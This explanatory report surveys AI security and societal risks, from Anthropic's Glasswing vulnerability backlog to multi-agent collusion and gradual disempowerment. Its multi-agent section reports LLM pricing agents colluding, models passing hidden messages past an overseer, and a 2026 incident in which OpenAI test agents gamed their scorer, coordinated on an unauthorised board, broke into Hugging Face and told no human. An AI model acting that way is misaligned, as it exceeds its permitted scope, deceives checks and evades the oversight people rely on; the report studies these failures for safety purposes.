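In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic itself also searched open-source software and published a running count of the results (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November, it had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, and the maintainers had patched 629.

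VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes at 217. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compares this with another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 and 629 come from different ways of counting. VulnCheck counted only the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. Neither figure includes flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Anthropic has an interest in its model looking useful.

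Even the larger figure shows a growing backlog. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals for 22 May, about 23 weeks earlier.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +126 |

If *f* reports arrive each week and maintainers patch *r* of them, the backlog grows by *f* − *r*. Here *f* is 149 and *r* is 23, so the backlog grows by 126 a week. At 23 patches a week, the November backlog would take nearly four years to clear even if no more reports arrived. A better search tool increases *f* but doesn't increase *r* unless it also helps maintainers check reports and write patches.

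Some of the reports in the backlog are false. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November and found that 19 described no vulnerability and the other six described low-severity ones. If all 3,225 unreviewed reports were wrong as often as those sent to curl, about 2,000 real flaws would still be waiting, more than the entire backlog in May, and maintainers would have spent time reading about 2,450 false reports.

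Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* acknowledges that the bottleneck is people's capacity to check and report flaws and to design and deploy patches. Large companies have the same difficulty. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in May as the company raced to fix weaknesses in its code. Better reports may help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks every flaw and supplies reproducible evidence before contacting a maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. But careful checking takes time, which limits how many flaws the search can report.

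Defenders do not have to fix everything at once. If attackers exploited 1.4% of the 4,458 outstanding flaws, defenders would need to fix only about 60. But it is hard to know which 60, and attackers with better AI might exploit many more. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now tells federal bodies to patch the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, judging them by evidence of exploitation, exposure to the internet and how easily an attack could be automated.

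Formal verification could eliminate some of this work. A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, not just the inputs somebody tested. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of labour. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found.

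Formal verification is the closest thing in software to a complete defence, but only within the limits of each proof. For one library, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and it would not stop a criminal from tricking an employee into handing over a password. Developers also have to redo some of the proof work when they change the code. Still, a proof removes a whole class of flaws at once, so verification could shrink the backlog in a way that faster searching cannot.

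### Why biology is harder to defend

Even if AI helped attackers and defenders equally in biology laboratories, defenders could still fall far behind, because protecting people from a new disease takes much longer than patching software. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but the first covid vaccines took about 11 months to go from a published genome to emergency approval. Manufacturers then had to make billions of doses and persuade people to take them. A new disease would keep spreading during such a delay.

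How much AI helps an attacker is disputed. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

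The trial is valuable because it measured hands-on work, whereas most tests of AI and biology consist of written questions. But so few people finished, about four in one group and five in the other, that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. We can also learn little from the trial about trained biologists, who have the practical skills that novices lack and might make better use of the AI's advice.

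The models tested are also well over a year old. Newer ones can work through much longer tasks and recover from more of their own mistakes. They may be better at working out why an experiment failed, which is where a novice is likely to get stuck. But physical skill may still be the main obstacle, in which case better advice would change little. Only a new trial with current models could settle this, and those models would also be out of date by the time researchers published the results.

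Since repair is so slow, prevention matters more in biology than in software. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that nobody needs their own DNA synthesis machine. These controls apply to materials and equipment, so they would still work after a capable AI model had spread. But they would protect against only some black balls. Bostrom thinks that being able to stop every such technology would require constant surveillance of everyone.

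### Building defences before the attackers arrive

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offered defensive acceleration (d/acc) as an alternative to surveillance. This approach needs no central authority. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would slow the spread of a new disease whether it came from nature, an accident or an attack, and nobody would have to identify the attacker. Verified software also protects against attackers without anyone having to identify them.

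One difficulty is telling which technologies are defensive. Mythos finds flaws for whoever is using it, so its effect depends on who has access. Cost is another problem. The Foresight Institute's d/acc scenario includes local electricity grids that can disconnect and keep running when the main grid fails. One commenter objected that enough batteries for several days are still prohibitively expensive, and even in the scenario, rich communities have robust backup while poorer regions remain exposed. Defences may also come too late. In a 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin considered a last resort in which governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two to gain time.

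In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner focuses on the time that defenders already have. She distinguishes the frontier of AI, which keeps getting more expensive to reach, from any fixed level of ability, which quickly gets cheaper. Policies that limit access to the largest computing clusters may slow the frontier, but the ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level. Even if only one company has an AI with that ability at first, a good home computer may be able to run one a few years later.

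Keeping such an ability away from criminals permanently would therefore require increasingly intrusive controls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with enough soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar point about real nuclear controls, which took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were somewhat enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

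Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between when a dangerous ability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During this time defenders know what is coming and can train the operators of power and water systems, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and plan for recovery. Much of this requires no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for putting more effort into such adaptation, alongside attempts to change what AI systems can do. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

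Project Glasswing is an adaptation buffer in practice. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations because it was worried about abuse. Mozilla used the model to find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* that in October the company opened access to more defenders through three tiers. Early access works best for an organisation like Mozilla that can both find and fix its flaws. A volunteer who maintains a small software library gets the reports but has no engineers to help fix the flaws.

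The buffer may also be much too short. The best open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. At 23 patches a week, open-source maintainers would fix only about 400 to 700 of Anthropic's outstanding reports in that time. Toner concedes that the buffer might be too short, or that several threats might arrive at once. A new technique could also suddenly make models already in circulation better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She does not claim that her approach would work against AI systems that try to take control.

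### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also try to make a model less dangerous before publishing it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still far above the previous model's 33%.

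Removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next, probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The method may work better in biology, where some dangerous knowledge is specialised and a model could lack it without becoming worse at everyday work. But anyone with enough skill and computing power can train the missing material back into an open-weight model.

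The loss also affects defenders, since checking one's own software takes many of the same skills as attacking someone else's. A large company can get these skills from a closed model through a programme like Glasswing. A small organisation that relies on Kimi would have only the weaker version, while a determined attacker could retrain it.

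## What can go wrong among AI systems that are each safe alone?

Most safety work makes a single AI system safer, as when Moonshot filters a model's training data. Developers train and test systems one at a time, although the systems will increasingly have to deal with one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Even if each system does exactly what its owner wants, the group can produce a result nobody wants.

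*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures among AI agents into three types. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a worse result than they could have had by cooperating. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI becomes more capable, but warn that conflict and collusion could get worse.

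### Miscoordination

Drivers can safely keep to the left or the right, as long as everybody around them does the same. If a share *x* of drivers follow one convention and the rest follow the other, two drivers who meet at random will clash 2*x*(1 − *x*) of the time. That is 18% of meetings when 10% of drivers follow the minority convention, and half of meetings when drivers are evenly split.

Hammond and colleagues tested this with language models that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which they took to require pulling over to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31. The researchers chose rules that were bound to clash, and GPT-3.5 is now very old. Still, the specialised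 pair failed more often because their training had made them less compatible, even though each model had learned its own job well.

Agents that can talk to each other should avoid many such failures, but talking helps little when they have to act in a split second or don't realise they disagree. For example, a personnel agent might write a new employee's start date as 3/4. The payroll agent could read this as 3 April and the agent that sets up computer accounts could read it as 4 March, and neither would have a reason to ask.

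Simple rules can also amplify each other's effects. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both sellers were asking about $24 million for a biology textbook, though either program's rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price. For example, if one program always charges 25% more than its rival and the other always charges 1% less, the price rises by about 24% a round, and a $100 book passes $24 million after 59 rounds.

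### Conflict

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to include wasted opportunities as well as fights. For example, two companies might each use an agent to manage fishing boats on the same lake, which holds 160 tonnes of fish. In the first season, each agent can catch either 40 or 80 tonnes. The remaining stock then grows by half, and the companies split it equally in the second season. The table shows each company's total catch over both seasons.

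| | Company B catches 40 first | Company B catches 80 first |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A catches 40 first** | A gets 100, B gets 100 | A gets 70, B gets 110 |
| **Company A catches 80 first** | A gets 110, B gets 70 | A gets 80, B gets 80 |

A gets 10 tonnes more by catching 80 tonnes in the first season, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two agents that each serve their owner faithfully will therefore empty the lake in the first season and get 80 tonnes each, instead of the 100 each they could have had. Making either agent more obedient to its owner would not prevent this.

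Real agents usually meet more than once, so they can respond to each other's restraint or greed. GovSim, a test that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, put groups of language-model agents in charge of a fishery, a pasture and a polluting industry over many rounds. The best of the 15 models tested kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Hammond and colleagues note that when one agent took too much, others often took more too. Newer models might foresee the collapse more clearly, but an agent that understands the table above perfectly still does best by catching 80. Foresight would help only if agents could also make their own restraint depend on everyone else's.

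Private information, which can lead rational rivals to fight, can also make ordinary negotiations fail. Suppose a seller's agent will accept anything above $40 for an item. The buyer values it at either $60 or $100, with equal probability, and only the buyer's agent knows which. Asking $60 guarantees a sale and a gain of $20. Asking just under $100 brings a gain of nearly $60 half the time, or about $30 on average, so the seller's agent asks for that. If the buyer values the item at $60, there is no sale, even though any price between $40 and $60 would have left both sides better off. On average, a quarter of the possible gains from trade are lost. Smarter agents do not remove this problem, because the buyer's agent still has a good reason to hide what the item is worth to the buyer.

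Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested a market of such agents, with some buying for simulated customers and others selling for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only when the search system found good matches for them, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. In a real market, businesses would soon notice this harmless-looking flaw and spend their money on speed instead of quality. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and a developer could probably train the flaw out of a buying agent.

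### How sellers can collude without an agreement

Collusion needs no secret meeting. Consider two shops that set their prices once a week. The table shows one shop's weekly profit.

| | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| **Own price is high** | 10 | 2 |
| **Own price is low** | 16 | 6 |

In a single week, a low price always earns more. But if the shops expect to compete for years, each can keep its price high for as long as the other does, and cut it permanently if the other undercuts it. Suppose a unit of profit next week is worth *δ* units this week. A shop that keeps its price high earns a total of 10/(1 − *δ*). One that undercuts earns 16 once and 6 a week from then on, for a total of 16 + 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*). High prices can last if *δ* is at least 0.6, so patient sellers can sustain them without communicating.

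The shops also have to see each other's prices. If a price cut goes unnoticed for an extra week, the shop that cut its price earns 16 twice, and *δ* has to be at least 0.77 for collusion to last. Anything that makes sellers less patient or less well informed should therefore weaken collusion.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models behave this way. Two copies of GPT-4 each set a price for a different firm, 300 times in a row. They could see both firms' past prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves, but they could not communicate. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or saying that the competitor was a machine.

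The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts, and under the first, total profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would have made. The link between lower prices and higher sales was not new information to the agents, so the second prompt changed only their emphasis.

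Fish and colleagues looked at the agents' notes to find out why prices stayed high. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. The researchers then went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again, and it set a substantially higher price. This experiment is stronger evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that drive its behaviour.

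The main result has held with newer models, though its size varies. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and again found prices above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) ran it with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. The wording of the prompt still mattered a great deal. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt but only 29% with the second, and the average price under the second was below that level. Adding a warning about collusion lowered prices but did not fully solve the problem. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level.

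Real competitors are rarely identical. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the AI sellers one feature at a time, mostly using versions of the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They made sellers patient or impatient by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
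| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One language model, one older learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience and data fit the theory. The result for model size is more worrying for a world of unequal AI systems, because a gap in ability did not bring prices down. The larger model set a high price first and the smaller one followed. Contrary to the theory, three sellers ended up with higher prices than two, although they took longer to reach them. Collusion among five sellers did not last.

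The way a company sets up its pricing agent also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where competition should push prices almost down to cost. Agents that chose a new price every period, after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices, kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of past results, and chose a range of prices to use over the next 25 periods, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. When different kinds of agent competed, one sometimes set a high price and the other stayed just below it, so both earned more than they would have under ordinary competition. A regulator who inspected only the model and its prompt could easily miss these effects.

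*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents (2024)* describes agents that sold several products and reached the same end by dividing the markets between them instead of raising prices directly.

Collusion outside markets could be more dangerous, because many safety methods use one AI to check another. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which one model tried to pass a hidden message to another while an equally capable overseer monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. The models succeeded more often when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, as two copies from the same developer might. They were instructed to hide messages, so the test doesn't show that they would choose to do so.

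### When every checker misses the same fault

A check can also fail without collusion. Suppose five AI systems review a piece of software, and each misses 10% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss a given fault is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that all five checkers share a base model, and that every copy misses the same 5% of faults. Suppose also that each checker still misses 10% of faults overall, and that the checkers' other misses are independent. Each then misses about 5.3% of the remaining faults.

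| Number of checkers | All miss, independent mistakes | All miss, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

The five checkers with a shared blind spot are 5,000 times as likely to let a fault through as five without one. Testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each checker alone is as good as before. The second checker helps, but the third, fourth and fifth add almost nothing. Even if the blind spot covered only 1% of faults, about 1 fault in 100 would get past all five.

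In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

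That last finding limits how much safety a buyer gains by using several suppliers. Variety can still help, since mixed teams did better than identical copies in some of the experiments on agent teams. But if the best models are converging on the same mistakes, five good checkers from five companies may provide much less protection than the independent column suggests. The 60% figure doesn't measure how large a shared blind spot is, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. To fill in the table for a real task, researchers would need to count how often all the checkers miss the same fault.

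Communication can make matters worse when agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias and distinguish it from monoculture collapse, in which similar agents share a weakness. Conformity bias occurred in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates, where every copy sometimes settled on the same wrong answer.

Correlated failure across an economy also removes backups. Switching to another bank or supplier does not help if it runs on the same model and fails at the same time.

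### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

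OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone on its own task, but many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way. Some agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly took part.

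The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about or get access to the test's scoring system | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
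| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

About 60% of the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding the scoring system, and about 30% by finding solutions or records. The agents aimed to make their cheating look legitimate to the automated scorer, but few seemed interested in deceiving people.

Communication let the agents coordinate. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of the work. The agents developed rules for claiming a job and for vetoing another agent's plan. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to run an experiment that could only benefit the others. The investigators think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

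It also weakened restraint. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." The group did sometimes hold a member back. When one agent asked whether it should email a researcher from a system the group had broken into, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. Almost none considered telling a human what was happening, and none did.

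Hammond and colleagues would call this collusion, because the agents cooperated when OpenAI wanted them kept apart. Some of the agents were already trying to cheat before they found one another, so this is not a clear example of safe agents becoming dangerous together. Forming a group made the cheating far more effective and gave agents that arrived later a reason to go along with it.

The agents were also nearly identical, since about 95% of those involved ran on one internal OpenAI research model and the rest on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The decisions of the 700 agents that joined therefore can't be counted as independent judgements that joining was acceptable. A disposition shared by copies of one model could explain much of the agreement. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases, which may have made them more willing to accept one another's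 requests.

The investigation itself had to rely on a model related to the agents it was checking. Three people could not read all the material, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of messages and participants are fairly reliable, but the figures for motives are less so.

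### From experiments to an economy of agents

The pricing experiments are much simpler than a real market. In them, demand hardly changes, new competitors seldom appear, and no manager steps in when a price looks odd. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary differences between companies would often weaken collusion, and that collusion would be hard to sustain among five sellers. This is somewhat reassuring about a busy online marketplace, but much less so about a town with two petrol stations or a route with two airlines.

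Evidence from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, suggests that such algorithms can collude outside the laboratory. A study by Assad and colleagues, summarised by Hammond and colleagues, found that adopting the algorithms raised margins by 9% across all places with more than one station, and by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software, which fits the finding that two different kinds of algorithm collude less well. These programs were far simpler than language models. Delta has since begun using generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, but such uses are too recent for comparable data to exist.

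Some experiments may understate the risk of collusion because they restrict how models can communicate. Fish and colleagues blocked every form of communication except prices. They point to a 2026 test by Andon Labs in which models could communicate in other ways and did so to collude. Agents in a real economy will have email, shared documents and common suppliers.

The Hugging Face incident shows that a large group of agents can organise itself within days, but we can't estimate from one incident how often this would happen. The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, many tasks were impossible, and the main model was never intended for release. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of the agents launched used the message board. That share could be low because most agents were well behaved or, much less reassuringly,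 because most never found the board.

The incident also doesn't show how agents with rival owners would treat one another. These agents had similar tasks, the same developer and no customers to compete for, so they had little to lose by sharing a discovery. A bank's agent might be far less willing to give up its own task for the sake of a competitor's. But two rival banks may rent the same model, and nobody has shown that working for different employers would keep the copies from treating each other as peers.

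Ownership also affects who can intervene. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. A single organisation can apply fewer of the necessary controls in the second setting than in the first, and fewer still in the third. The Hugging Face attack began in the first setting, which is the easiest to control. OpenAI ran all the agents and held their transcripts, yet the activity continued for days. If the same 1,200 agents had belonged to 50 companies, no single company could have stopped them all, and investigators would have needed 50 sets of records to work out what had happened.

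## Could people lose control without any AI seizing it?

People could lose control of the future even if every AI system obeyed its owner, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which broke the rules of their test. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could replace people in the economy, culture and the state until people have little influence over any of them, without anybody seizing power.

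### The argument in steps

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work and thought.
2. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes that need.
3. Competition punishes firms and governments that keep people involved anyway.
4. When people lose influence over one system, they find it harder to keep their influence over the others.
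5. People therefore end up unable to command resources or change outcomes, possibly for ever.

The least familiar claim is that institutions serve people because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that countries that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that get their money from oil have less reason to listen to their citizens, and a government that got most of its taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

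The oil comparison is inconclusive, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them.

Wages have made up about 60% of American economic output for over a century, and most consumers have money to spend because they work. Earlier machines replaced people at narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to jobs that machines could not do. AI may eventually compete for those jobs too.

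Culture has had a cruder safeguard, because a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could spread and maintain an ideology by themselves, that ideology could do much more harm to people and still survive.

Kulveit and colleagues think that using one system to repair another often just moves the problem. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, citizens keep their spending power but now depend on payments from a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

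### Two earlier accounts

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) explains how AI could follow instructions and still fail people. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, and trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than actual ones. If it rewards an AI system for lower figures, the system may begin by preventing burglaries. Once the easy improvements run out, it could lower the figures just as well by discouraging victims from reporting burglaries.

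People can correct such measures for a while. Eventually the systems become too complex for people to do this without more AI, and that AI also has measurable targets. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a time. He also described a more abrupt ending, in which some systems seek influence for themselves and many stop cooperating at once during a crisis, but the argument for gradual disempowerment does not depend on it.

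Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) added an account of competition between firms. In his main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies then trade mostly with one another, because people are too slow. Together they cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, so they can keep going without anyone outside the group. People enjoy cheap goods for years and cannot easily show a court that the companies have harmed them. Finally, the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

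Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate instead of losing the business. He calls the process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" because it continues regardless of which company takes each step. Making one company's AI safe, or closing that company down, would not stop the process if a competitor took over its role. Critch therefore wants people to reduce competitive pressure as well as make individual systems safer.

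### How quickly competition punishes caution

Suppose a firm with half of a market has a person approve every major decision, and its rivals do not. Each year, the delay reduces the firm's sales by 5% relative to theirs. After *t* years its sales are 0.95<sup>*t*</sup> times its rivals', so its market share is 0.95<sup>*t*</sup>/(1 + 0.95<sup>*t*</sup>), which is 37% after ten years and 26% after twenty. The table shows the results for other starting shares and penalties.

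| Yearly penalty | Starting share | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 37% | 26% |
| 5% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| 1% | 50% | 47% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% for five years, then none | 50% | 44% | 44% |

The size of the penalty and how long it lasts matter most. At 5% a year, the firm would take about 90 years to shrink from half the market to 1%, which leaves plenty of time for a government to act. At 20% it would take about 21 years. The penalty could well grow as AI gets faster, because a day's wait for approval is a much bigger handicap against rivals that decide in a minute than against rivals that take a week.

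The cautious firm's sales can also grow while its market share falls. If its rivals grow by 10% a year, it still grows by 4.5% a year and more than doubles in size over twenty years. It could survive indefinitely, though its investors might insist on dropping the approvals long before the twenty years are up.

The example also assumes that human approval brings no benefits. If each rival had a 5% chance each year of making a mistake that destroyed it, the rivals as a group would on average grow no faster than the cautious firm. Some customers might also pay more for a product that a person had checked.

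Finally, a country could require every firm to keep human approval, which would remove the penalty for doing so among domestic competitors. The country might then grow more slowly than its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could become those whose people have the least influence.

### Could owners and voters stay in charge?

A fully automated firm still has shareholders. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people who lose their wages can still live on what they own or on taxes that the government redistributes. Hanson made a similar objection about uploads. Davidson adds that AI could invest the owners' money for them.

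Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way, because most own little. But a few owners and officials would then hold the power, so humanity as a whole would not have lost it. He guesses that if people solve the alignment problem, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He describes his notes as very rough.

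Kulveit replied that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights, just as people on benefits depend on it to collect the taxes that fund them. Someone else, replying on his behalf, argued that people who could no longer earn a living would all be in the position of pensioners. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

Kulveit also doubts that formal authority will continue to carry real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne after he too defied Parliament. So the example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but not that the power will be lost without anyone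 noticing.

### Would good advice be enough?

Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main countries and AI companies could lose control if they had truthful, superintelligent advisers. The advisers would warn them, and the leaders would be few enough to reach a deal. They would also interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

One reply is that leaders already ignore good advice. Another is that some might knowingly accept a bargain that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI took over. Those who accepted would gain an advantage in the meantime and put pressure on everyone else. A third is that an adviser might serve an institution instead of the person in charge of it. A government's AI could be perfectly loyal to the state and still leave the president with nothing to do but approve its decisions.

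Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view. In it, users prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells hard truths and persuade themselves that nothing is missing. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and he thinks that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects.

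Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts in a way that is not terrible, and he thinks people could lose control even with such systems. Davidson thinks the argument works best if AI does not seek power but also does not fully serve people's interests. He doubts that this state would last, because millions of AI researchers could work on improving it.

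He also thinks people can deal with a gradual problem as it appears, with better information and better AI. That is a good reason not to write detailed plans now, but it depends on people noticing the problem while they still have the influence to correct it, which Christiano doubted.

### Richer with a smaller share

People can lose influence without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

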